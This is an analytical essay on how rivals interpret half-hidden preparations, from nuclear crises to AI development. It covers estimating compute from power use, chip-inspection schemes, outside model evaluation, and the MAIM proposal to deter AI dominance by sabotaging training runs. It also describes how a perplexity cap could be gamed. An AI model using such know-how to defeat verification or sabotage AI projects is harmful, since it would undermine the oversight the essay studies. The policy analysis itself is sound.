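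Some of Iran's other work was harder to see. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) reports that from about March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected signs that Iranian scientists were quietly doing computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that could help them build a bomb. In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began to explore a faster route to a crude device, though American officials did not take this as a decision to build one. Iran had boasted of its nuclear potential in early 2024, hoping to deter an attack, but became much quieter as its position weakened. It tried to look less threatening while secretly moving closer to a weapon, and the secret research became a key factor in Israel's decision to strike.

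AFP's *Israel army says had intel Iran nuclear programme* (2025) reported the Israeli military's announcement that Iran was nearing the "point of no return". Yet according to Ynet's *Operation Narnia*, neither the CIA nor Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed that Iran had begun turning its uranium into a weapon. The United States and Israel differed more over how much warning they would get. By the spring of 2025, Israeli analysts were no longer confident that they would notice in time if Khamenei changed his mind about building a bomb. An Israeli quoted in The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* asked what would happen if Iran went for a bomb "and there is no way for us to notice". Among these cases, this is the clearest example of a government attacking partly because it feared preparations it could not see.

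Israel also had an unusually good opportunity to attack. In 2024 it had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems, which made an attack much less risky than before. American agencies noticed Israeli preparations for war late that year, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been inclined to strike before the findings of May and June. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that his officials had also become more worried about missing a threat after Hamas surprised them in October 2023. Greater openness might have weakened the case for attacking, but Israel would still have had the opportunity.

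After the bombing, outsiders could see less of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attack began but never went. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation. By September inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station. Iran had also objected that two inspectors took pages describing the interior of its underground Fordow plant back to Vienna in May. The agency apologised for the oversight and said the pages did not compromise the plant's security. American aircraft bombed Fordow the following month. Nothing links the pages to the raid, but a government in Iran's position has an obvious reason to regard inspectors as a danger.

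Later evidence has not shown that Iran decided to build a bomb before June 2025. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and President Trump said that Iran had been two weeks from a nuclear weapon. In written testimony that March, Gabbard stated that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the first bombing (Time, 2026). But she told the senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). The statements could both be true, since Iran could clear rubble without rebuilding centrifuges, but neither supports Trump's two-week claim.

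In June 2026, after three months of war, the IAEA's assessment had hardly changed, according to Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026). In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported. The attacks, which were prompted by fear of what Iran was hiding, had given it more reason to hide. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

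### Comparing the cases

| Preparation | What the rival could see | What it concluded | Response | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiters in Turkey | Mostly open, but no inspection | A first-strike threat | Protests, then missiles in Cuba | Vulnerable nuclear missiles, as they appeared |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Half-hidden until mid-October 1962, then much clearer | First defensive, then offensive | Blockade, with air strikes prepared | Offensive missiles, and short-range nuclear weapons nobody had found |
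| Tallinn line | Half-hidden | Possibly a missile defence | Racing: multiple warheads | Air defence |
| Egypt, 1967 | Half-hidden: troops visible, plans not | Waiting was too dangerous | First strike | No known order to attack in June |
| Exercises under the Stockholm rules | Open | Exercises | No attack | Exercises |
| Osirak | Mostly open, but future use uncertain | A future source of bombs | Air strike | Disputed; a secret programme followed |
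| Iraq, 2003 | Half-hidden, with better access near the end | Active weapons programmes | Invasion | The weapons were gone |
| Iran, June 2025 | Half-hidden, with the main plants inspected | Israel and the US disagreed about the urgency | Air strikes | No known decision to build a bomb |

Three of the four preparations that ended in an attack were half-hidden, all but Osirak, which gives the claim some support. But the table cannot show how much more dangerous half-hidden preparations are, because it lists famous cases, and those are mostly ones that went wrong. Analysts also see many half-hidden preparations every year that lead to nothing worse than a report raising concern.

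The responses match the balance of strength at least as well as they match how much rivals could see. Israel in 1967, 1981 and 2025 and the United States in 2003 attacked countries that their military planners expected to defeat or damage with acceptable losses. The United States was less willing to strike the Soviet Union, which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and responded to its half-hidden preparations with a blockade and new warheads. A record of deception probably mattered too. Iraq and Iran had both been caught hiding nuclear work, so their rivals put little trust in what they later disclosed.

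The hidden column of such a table will always be too short, because historians can include only programmes that somebody eventually found. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards began to expand its biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments knew very little about the programme in its early years, so they did not respond. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The leak made American officials suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

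The programme provoked nobody in those early years, but its secrecy left other countries without defences against weapons they did not know existed, a harm that a comparison limited to provocations would miss. Washington and London did not threaten an attack when they learned about the programme. They pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private and kept most of what they knew from the public, because they wanted his reforms to survive.

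## What a rival can see of AI preparations, and what could be shown to it

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in laboratories that looked ordinary from outside. A government would find it harder to hide a large AI programme, because training a leading model takes buildings, electricity and chips in quantities that outsiders notice. Most AI preparations are still half-hidden, even when nobody has tried to disguise them. A rival can estimate how much computing power an AI developer owns, but it seldom knows which algorithms the developer uses, how capable its unreleased models are or what anyone means to do with them.

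| Sign | What it reveals | Harmless explanations that also fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | A rough upper limit on computing | Serving customers, renting out capacity |
| Chip purchases | Plans to expand | A national cloud service, fear of losing supplies |
| Staff who stop publishing | Their work has become sensitive, or has stopped | Commercial secrecy, a new job, an official request to pause |
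| Unreleased models | The developer may have something stronger than it sells | Safety tests, high running costs, an unfinished product |
| A new government task force | Leaders think AI is important | Regulation, defence, reassuring the public |

### Buildings, power and chips

An observer can turn a site's electricity use into a rough estimate of its computing power. Suppose a data centre draws 140 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site then holds about 100,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, 100 days of training, or 8.64 million seconds, comes to

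100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The true figure could be several times higher or lower, since newer chips do much more work per watt and a satellite photograph of the roof does not show which chips are inside. The estimate is also only an upper limit for training, because the same chips could spend those 100 days answering customers' questions. Detailed power readings might help separate the two, since customer demand rises and falls over the day while a training run continues through the night. But developers can fill the quiet hours with other work. Some training also resembles customer use. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts, so much of the work is running the model, as it is when customers use it.

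Even an observer who was certain that a training run was under way would not know its purpose, because a model that can find faults in its owner's software can also find them in an enemy's.

Chip purchases are equally ambiguous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is making rapid progress in AI, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips also has a good reason to buy early, whatever it wants them for. Export restrictions therefore make stockpiling weaker evidence of a hostile plan.

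A company that buys chips has to house and power them, so chip purchases, new buildings and rising power use are usually one piece of evidence rather than three.

### Researchers who fall silent

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals and found that the leading nuclear fission researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He was right, and Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the work.

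Silence from AI researchers is usually weak evidence of hostility, because companies with harmless projects also keep many of their best methods secret from competitors. A sudden change can be more informative. If 30 per cent of hostile projects but only 3 per cent of harmless ones abruptly stop publishing in a field, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a rival that had put the chance of hostility at 1 per cent would raise it to about 9 per cent after seeing a project do so.

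One such change took place in the autumn of 2026. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. Google's work came to a near standstill in November.

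A foreign analyst who noticed only the silence might have reasoned as Flyorov did and concluded that the companies were secretly breaking codes for their government. That would have been partly right, since two of them had already found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But it would have been wrong about what they were doing at the time, because their researchers had stopped work, which produces the same silence as working in secret. The analyst also couldn't have counted the three companies' silence as three separate signs, since the same agency had asked all of them to stop.

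According to Geo News, the NSA is considering further rules that might require AI industry researchers to hold government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and might give the agency a first look at any important result. Such rules would make it normal for research in this field to go unpublished, so a rival could infer less from missing papers. But the rival could easily notice the rules themselves, and would probably worry more about a code-breaking agency demanding to see important results first than about a few missing papers.

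### Unreleased models and a new task force

A model that a company has built but not released is one of the hardest things for a rival to assess. The company may be testing it for safety, or the model may be too expensive to run for ordinary customers. The government may also have blocked its release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei could not establish why the administration keeps this quiet. From abroad, a model that failed a government test would look much like one that the government had decided to keep for itself.

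The administration's AI task force is similarly ambiguous. It is called the "Super Intelligence Force", which sounds more like a weapons programme than a regulator, and its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A rival could easily take his appointment as a sign that Washington sees AI mainly as a tool for spying. VandeHei thinks the appointment was almost certainly about safety, because Clayton oversees the NSA, and no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to test the most powerful models. Both explanations could be true, since the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as testing models.

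### DeepSeek's R1 and the observability problem

Under the MAIM proposal, states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. This works only if states notice such bids in time, and AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they would.

Computing power, chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. The article's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on their leading models, and needed much less infrastructure. The release shocked financial markets and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

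R1 is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but weaker evidence that progress is invisible. DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier, and in December 2024 it published a detailed technical report on the model from which it built R1. Analysts could have anticipated much of this from what the company published online. R1 was also roughly level with a model OpenAI had already released, so a government that missed it had underestimated a competitor but had not missed a bid for dominance.

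AI Frontiers also warns that progress may come too fast to observe. An intelligence service may need weeks to collect and check evidence, and a laboratory might make and use a breakthrough in less time. A government that expects this has a reason to act on the first alarming report. Its rival can work this out, which creates the mutual fear in Schelling's story of the burglar.

The number of places to watch also makes monitoring difficult. At least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, some of them at several sites, and there are more in allied countries. According to AI Frontiers, China currently has the easier task because security at Western laboratories is lax. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to the state, but they publish many of their models for anyone to download and examine. Having many sites makes ideas harder to track, but it does less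 to hide the scale of training, because a company's largest training runs still need very large data centres even if its researchers are spread over ten cities.

Finally, watching a rival this closely means spying on it. An agent who can report how far a laboratory has got can probably steal its methods too, so a government that catches one cannot tell whether the agent was sent to monitor progress or to steal. States may also plant false information. AI Frontiers expects them to understate their progress to avoid sabotage, and a government that catches its rival doing this will have less reason to believe the next reassurance, even if it is true.

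### Why ordinary arms control suits AI badly

Two governments that do not trust their spies might agree to inspections instead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that this would work for AI. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, they argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control.

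Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector cannot tell them apart without closely examining the models, the data and the work the chips are doing. Because AI is also deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy, such an inspection will reveal many secrets unrelated to the agreement. An agreement might still be possible if AI had only one of these features. A quick inspection would be enough if military systems were easy to recognize, and states could tolerate a thorough one if AI were confined to a few special buildings.

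Nuclear technology is easier in both respects. It needs large, distinctive plants that are separate from most of the economy. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment at a declared plant without seeing the country's banking records or its companies' software, whereas an inspector at a large data centre might come across both.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI as a whole. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree on standards that set military systems apart, such as special hardware, safety protocols or watermarks that outsiders can verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since they could charge governments more for approved systems, keep access to markets that would otherwise exclude them and receive public help with the cost of complying.

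The idea fits Jervis's finding that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell offensive and defensive postures apart. However, a watermark proves something only about the systems that carry it. A government preparing a secret attack would leave the watermark off its military model, which would then look like a civilian one. Special hardware might work better if military models needed it, but at present the same chips can run either kind. The cartel would therefore do more to help honest governments show which of their systems were military than to expose a dishonest one.

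### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

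The public already knew that something had happened, because on 2 December the NSA had urged the operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies without describing them. Many people assumed the worst. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations says he thinks they misread the warning. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", and the price of bitcoin fell, although American agencies had said explicitly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm these fears after a week of mixed messages.

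A foreign government would have had more specific worries. The NSA had learned of the weaknesses before anyone else outside the companies, and breaking foreign codes is part of its job. VandeHei reports that the private conversations began in the summer, so the agency may have had months to use what it knew. A rival cannot work out how long this period lasted without the dates of the discoveries. It also cannot confirm that the threat is not immediate without knowing the methods. VandeHei writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A rival that believed this might look at a large American data centre and wonder whether it was about to be used to break codes, since it cannot see what the computers are doing.

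The best evidence of a defensive purpose is that the Americans issued a warning. An agency that wanted to keep exploiting a weakness would prefer that nobody changed their encryption, and this warning reached everyone, including America's rivals. But the NSA may have feared that others would soon find the same weaknesses and decided to protect its own networks first. Changing encryption now also would not protect old messages. Intelligence services can record encrypted traffic and keep it until they learn how to read it, so a rival could fear for its past secrets even if it followed the advice at once.

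The companies had a good reason not to say more, since publishing the methods would have let attackers use them. But when they offered reassurance that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, they also told other researchers where not to look. The news that two companies had succeeded separately also suggested that a third could do so with a similar model.

### Reactions in China and Russia

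Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government appears to have responded officially by 7 December. The published reactions came from a journalist and an industry analyst.

Hu Dingkun, a reporter for China's state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, studied the wording of the American warnings of 2 December. Hu (2026) noticed that the agencies had written "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural, and inferred that more than one company had found something. He also concluded that the findings went beyond Anthropic's theoretical attack on a newer type of cryptography, published on 30 November. The joint statement supports him on both points. He thought the unpublished findings were probably more dangerous to encryption now in use, which is plausible but harder to confirm. But he also quoted the Israeli cryptographer Yehuda Lindell, who judged from the official wording that nobody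 could exploit the weaknesses today.

A commentary on the website of Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, complained that the United States' refusal to give specifics had led to rumours. Hu wrote this one too, so both pieces express one journalist's view.

Nikolaev (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti that Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at the consultancy Mobile Research Group, considered the danger to encryption theoretical. Vesti (2026) also quoted him as saying that Russian cryptography was good. These remarks do not show what the Russian intelligence services believe. The lack of an official statement does not show that either government is calm, since an alarmed government might also say nothing.

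Chinese researchers were doing related work before the American warning. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a 30 November report in which researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future advances in computing. This supports the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian, whom Geo News quotes as saying "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and who told Reuters that the NSA's restrictions would fail because foreign companies would carry on.

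### Showing how much computing goes where

A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to decide how much to reveal. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists both concealing AI facilities and offering transparency among the ways to avert an attack on them, but the more a state conceals, the less transparency it can offer.

Several proposals would let inspectors check how a country uses its chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one in detail. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, including the data and the code. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the saved records and ask the developer to account for them. They could then repeat small parts of the training to check that the log was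 genuine.

Inspectors could detect a hidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. If the run used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, a chip chosen at random would have a 99 per cent chance of not being part of it. The chance that none of 300 such chips took part is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. The calculation fails if the country keeps some chips off the register, so governments would also have to track chips from the factory.

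A rival government could check such a system if its own inspectors, or inspectors it trusted, took part. But the system would mostly confirm the scale of a country's computing, which the rival could already estimate from outside. It might prove that a training run was smaller than an agreed limit, but not what the finished model was for. The register would also reveal where the chips were, which is useful to anyone planning an attack, and whoever repeated the training would need to see some of the developer's code and data. The two governments could limit the exposure of code and data by having the training repeated on a sealed computer that reported only whether the log was correct. But both would have to trust that computer, and AI Frontiers warns against relying on verification tools that do not exist yet.

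### Letting outsiders test the models

Outside evaluators can report how capable a model is, which chip inspectors would miss. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the following month, described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

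A foreign government could read these reports but could not repeat the tests, and the redactions might cover what it most wanted to know. It would also have to trust evaluators chosen by an American company to speak up if the company were building a weapon for the American government, and the evaluators might never see such a project. The present arrangements therefore reveal little to a rival, but they would also do little to reassure it. Evaluators from a country that both sides trusted could do more, but only if governments let them into secret projects as well as commercial ones.

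### Announcing a delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Smaller-scale research would continue.

A rival would struggle to check this from outside, because the company can use the same chips for other work and its power consumption need not fall. Chip inspections of the kind Shavit describes could confirm it. Even a rival that believed the announcement would have little reason to relax, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The announcement also revealed roughly when the next large training run was due to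 start, which would help a competitor and would help a saboteur even more.

### Agreeing on a cap

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

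Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

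Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could obey the cap and keep building more dangerous models.

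Perplexity could be easy to game. Suppose a company averages its model's predictions with a blind guess that gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability. The probability of a typical correct word falls by about half, so the perplexity nearly doubles and the model looks much weaker. But the model still ranks the possible next words in the same order, so if it always picks the top one, it will write exactly the same text as before.

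To check a score, a rival government would have to run the model on text that the company had not chosen, and look inside the model for tricks of this kind. It would also need to know that this was the company's best model, which no test of the model itself could show. A rival that had estimated from power use how much computing went into the model could use an honest score to work out roughly how efficient the company's algorithms were, which it could not have learned by watching the building.

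## Racing, hardening or attack: how a rival might answer half-seen AI preparations

A government that notices another country's data centres growing and that its researchers have gone quiet can speed up its own AI work, strengthen its defences, or attack the project to stop it. An attack requires much stronger evidence than racing or hardening, so those two are the likelier responses to a half-hidden programme. But they can make a later attack more likely, because the other country will see only part of them and may assume the worst.

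Most writing on this subject is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Some is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all tasks.

### Racing

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each country decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a steady pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either country accelerates,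 both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

A country facing a steady rival gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the value of a better chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues don't assign numbers to the quantities, so the table uses invented ones (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3) to show what one country can expect.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
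|---|---|---|
| Both develop steadily | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 56 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

If the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both developed steadily. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Openness alone does not solve it, because a country would still accelerate even if it could see its rival developing steadily.

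If the shared cost is 20, what each country can see matters much more. Each prefers to match its rival if it knows whether the rival is staying steady or accelerating. If it is unsure, it does better to accelerate when it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is accelerating. Suppose a country starts with an estimate of 10 per cent and then notices a half-built data centre, which is three times as likely if the rival is accelerating as if it is staying steady. Its estimate rises to 25 per cent, so it accelerates. The rival may have been building the data centre for ordinary customers, but it now faces a country that is accelerating, so it has good reason to accelerate too.

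Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the benefits, costs and probabilities, so both know who is ahead. Real governments often don't, and a small extension of the model shows why that could matter. In the table, accelerating against a steady rival adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of being first. Suppose it adds only 5 points when one side is far ahead. With A and B as before, accelerating is then worth 16 in a close race and 4 in a lopsided one. If the shared cost is 10, two countries that know the race is lopsided can both stay steady. If they can't tell, and each thinks the race is more likely close than lopsided, both accelerate.

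Uncertainty can also keep rivals from racing. If the race is close but both countries think it probably is not, they stay steady, and openness would set them racing. An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, similarly finds that the danger of an AI disaster grows as competing teams know more about each other's capabilities. A half-hidden lead therefore speeds up a race mainly when each side wrongly believes that the other is close.

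Rumours that AGI is near are also dangerous. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the race run for many rounds, with each country keeping to one pace until somebody builds AGI. If p is the chance that nobody builds it in a given round, steady development is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here C is what each country earns per round while both are steady, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With the numbers from the table and a shared cost of 10, C has to exceed F by only about 0.7 if p is 90 per cent, but by 6 if p falls to 50 per cent. A government that hears a credible rumour of a rival's breakthrough may therefore abandon a restraint that had suited it for years.

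However, a rival that glimpses another country's lead does not always race to catch up. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would respond with more espionage. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results would change if coming second brought a large advantage.

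A government that races may also make itself a target. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the race ends.

### Hardening

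Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI development into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by defending, hiding or strengthening data centres, or keeping spares. Most of the cost comes at the start, and heavy security can slow a country's own AI work. An attacker can also target whatever the owner has left unprotected, such as a power line or a senior researcher.

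Denial often produces new ambiguous signs. A rival that sees an excavation, extra guards and chips going to an unnamed site cannot easily tell whether the owner fears sabotage or is preparing something it expects others to want to sabotage. Suppose 80 per cent of projects aimed at dominance would go underground, but only 20 per cent of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing tunnelling should raise a 10 per cent suspicion that a project is aimed at dominance to about 31 per cent. But if the rival has been threatening sabotage, perhaps 60 per cent of ordinary projects would go underground too, and the same sight should raise the suspicion only to about 13 per cent. A rival that forgets the effect of its own threats will overestimate the danger.

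Tunnelling can alarm even a rival that gets this calculation right, because it sets a deadline for attacking. A data centre that missiles can reach this year may be out of reach next year, so a government that is undecided about attacking has a reason to decide quickly. Israel faced a similar deadline at Osirak and bombed the reactor before it began operating.

A rival that feels threatened may also harden its forces, with similar results. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, notes that Russian worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean. He thinks a state that feared an AI-enabled first strike might hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or even inside its enemy's territory. Its leaders might see this as a precaution, but an enemy that discovered even one hidden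 warhead would probably think an attack was under way.

Open hardening is safer if it adds no offensive power. Mueller argues that resilience measures generally threaten nobody, though they can be inefficient. A country can announce that it is adding spare power supplies or keeping backup facilities in allied countries without giving their exact locations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on this idea. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. A government that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to attack the leader. But work on countering new weapons needs some secrecy, so a rival would probably see only part of this as well.

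Punishment means threatening to retaliate. This should work fairly well against missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres, because the victim would know who was responsible and has nuclear weapons. It works less well against a quiet cyberattack, which the victim may be unable to trace. Mueller and his RAND colleagues also warn that a country losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for crippling the leader's, so the threat would have to target something it valued more. Punishment also requires some openness, because a threat can't deter a rival that hasn't heard it.

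Reassurance means making peace look better than an attack, for example by sharing technology, letting outsiders observe a project or deliberately leaving it easy to sabotage. Mueller points out that this conflicts with denial: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He expects foreign observers to believe actions over words and to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, so a government that promises openness while digging tunnels probably won't reassure them much.

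### Attack: the MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They assume that no great power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain lasting control over it. A threatened state would first spy on the rival's project. If the project looked dangerous enough, the state might secretly sabotage it, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run the cooling or the power supply, then bomb the data centres, and as a last resort threaten other targets. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would try for dominance.

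Deterrence by sabotage works only if a state can detect a rival's AI project and judge its purpose. Otherwise, it may sabotage a data centre that only serves customers' queries. The rival also has to know roughly what will provoke sabotage and recognise an attack as a limited warning. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the powers to discuss the steps of escalation in advance and to accept inspections.

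False alarms could arise in several ways. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states should act if a rival begins an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They distinguish this from present AI research, in which people use AI as an assistant. The two could look the same from outside, since both involve large numbers of AI systems working day and night in a data centre. The change may also be gradual, with people checking a little less of the work each month.

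Sabotage can cause a false alarm. A state that wants the option of cutting power to a data centre has to break into the electricity network beforehand, and a rival that finds the intruders may think the state is preparing for a general war. Because training runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons, a developer who expects sabotage may blame a foreign government for a software fault, while one who does not expect it may mistake real sabotage for a fault and miss the warning.

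Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. They called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and feared that states would attack too early on poor intelligence. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a government would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, and so might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

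That last point is strong but slightly overstated, because a government whose project is sabotaged also loses what it has spent. Suppose a project costs 30 and would be worth 100. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping it, the government still gains 20 on average by trying. It should give up only if it thinks sabotage is more than 70 per cent likely to succeed. MAIM would therefore deter expensive and easily damaged projects better than cheap or well-protected ones, which gives determined governments another reason to harden their projects.

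Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could already lead frightened states to attack, and agreed steps of escalation would at least slow them down. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They answer critics who want a precise red line by arguing that vague threats can deter too, as with American warnings of a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack.

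The first reply is persuasive, because states would worry about a rival's superintelligence whether or not anyone had named their response. But a published doctrine can still change what they do by making sabotage seem normal to officials and encouraging them to prepare for it. A vague threat also works better when the forbidden act is obvious. Everyone would notice a power grid collapse, but a half-hidden AI project might cross a vague line without its owner or its rival being sure it had.

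Hendrycks and Khoja are least convincing when they say that a rival which hardens its project and rejects demands for openness would give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. A frightened government with a harmless project might do both. American officials drew the same inference from Iraq's behaviour before 2003, although its weapons were already gone. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison partly weakens their case, because inspectors could see much less of the programme after the bombing than before.

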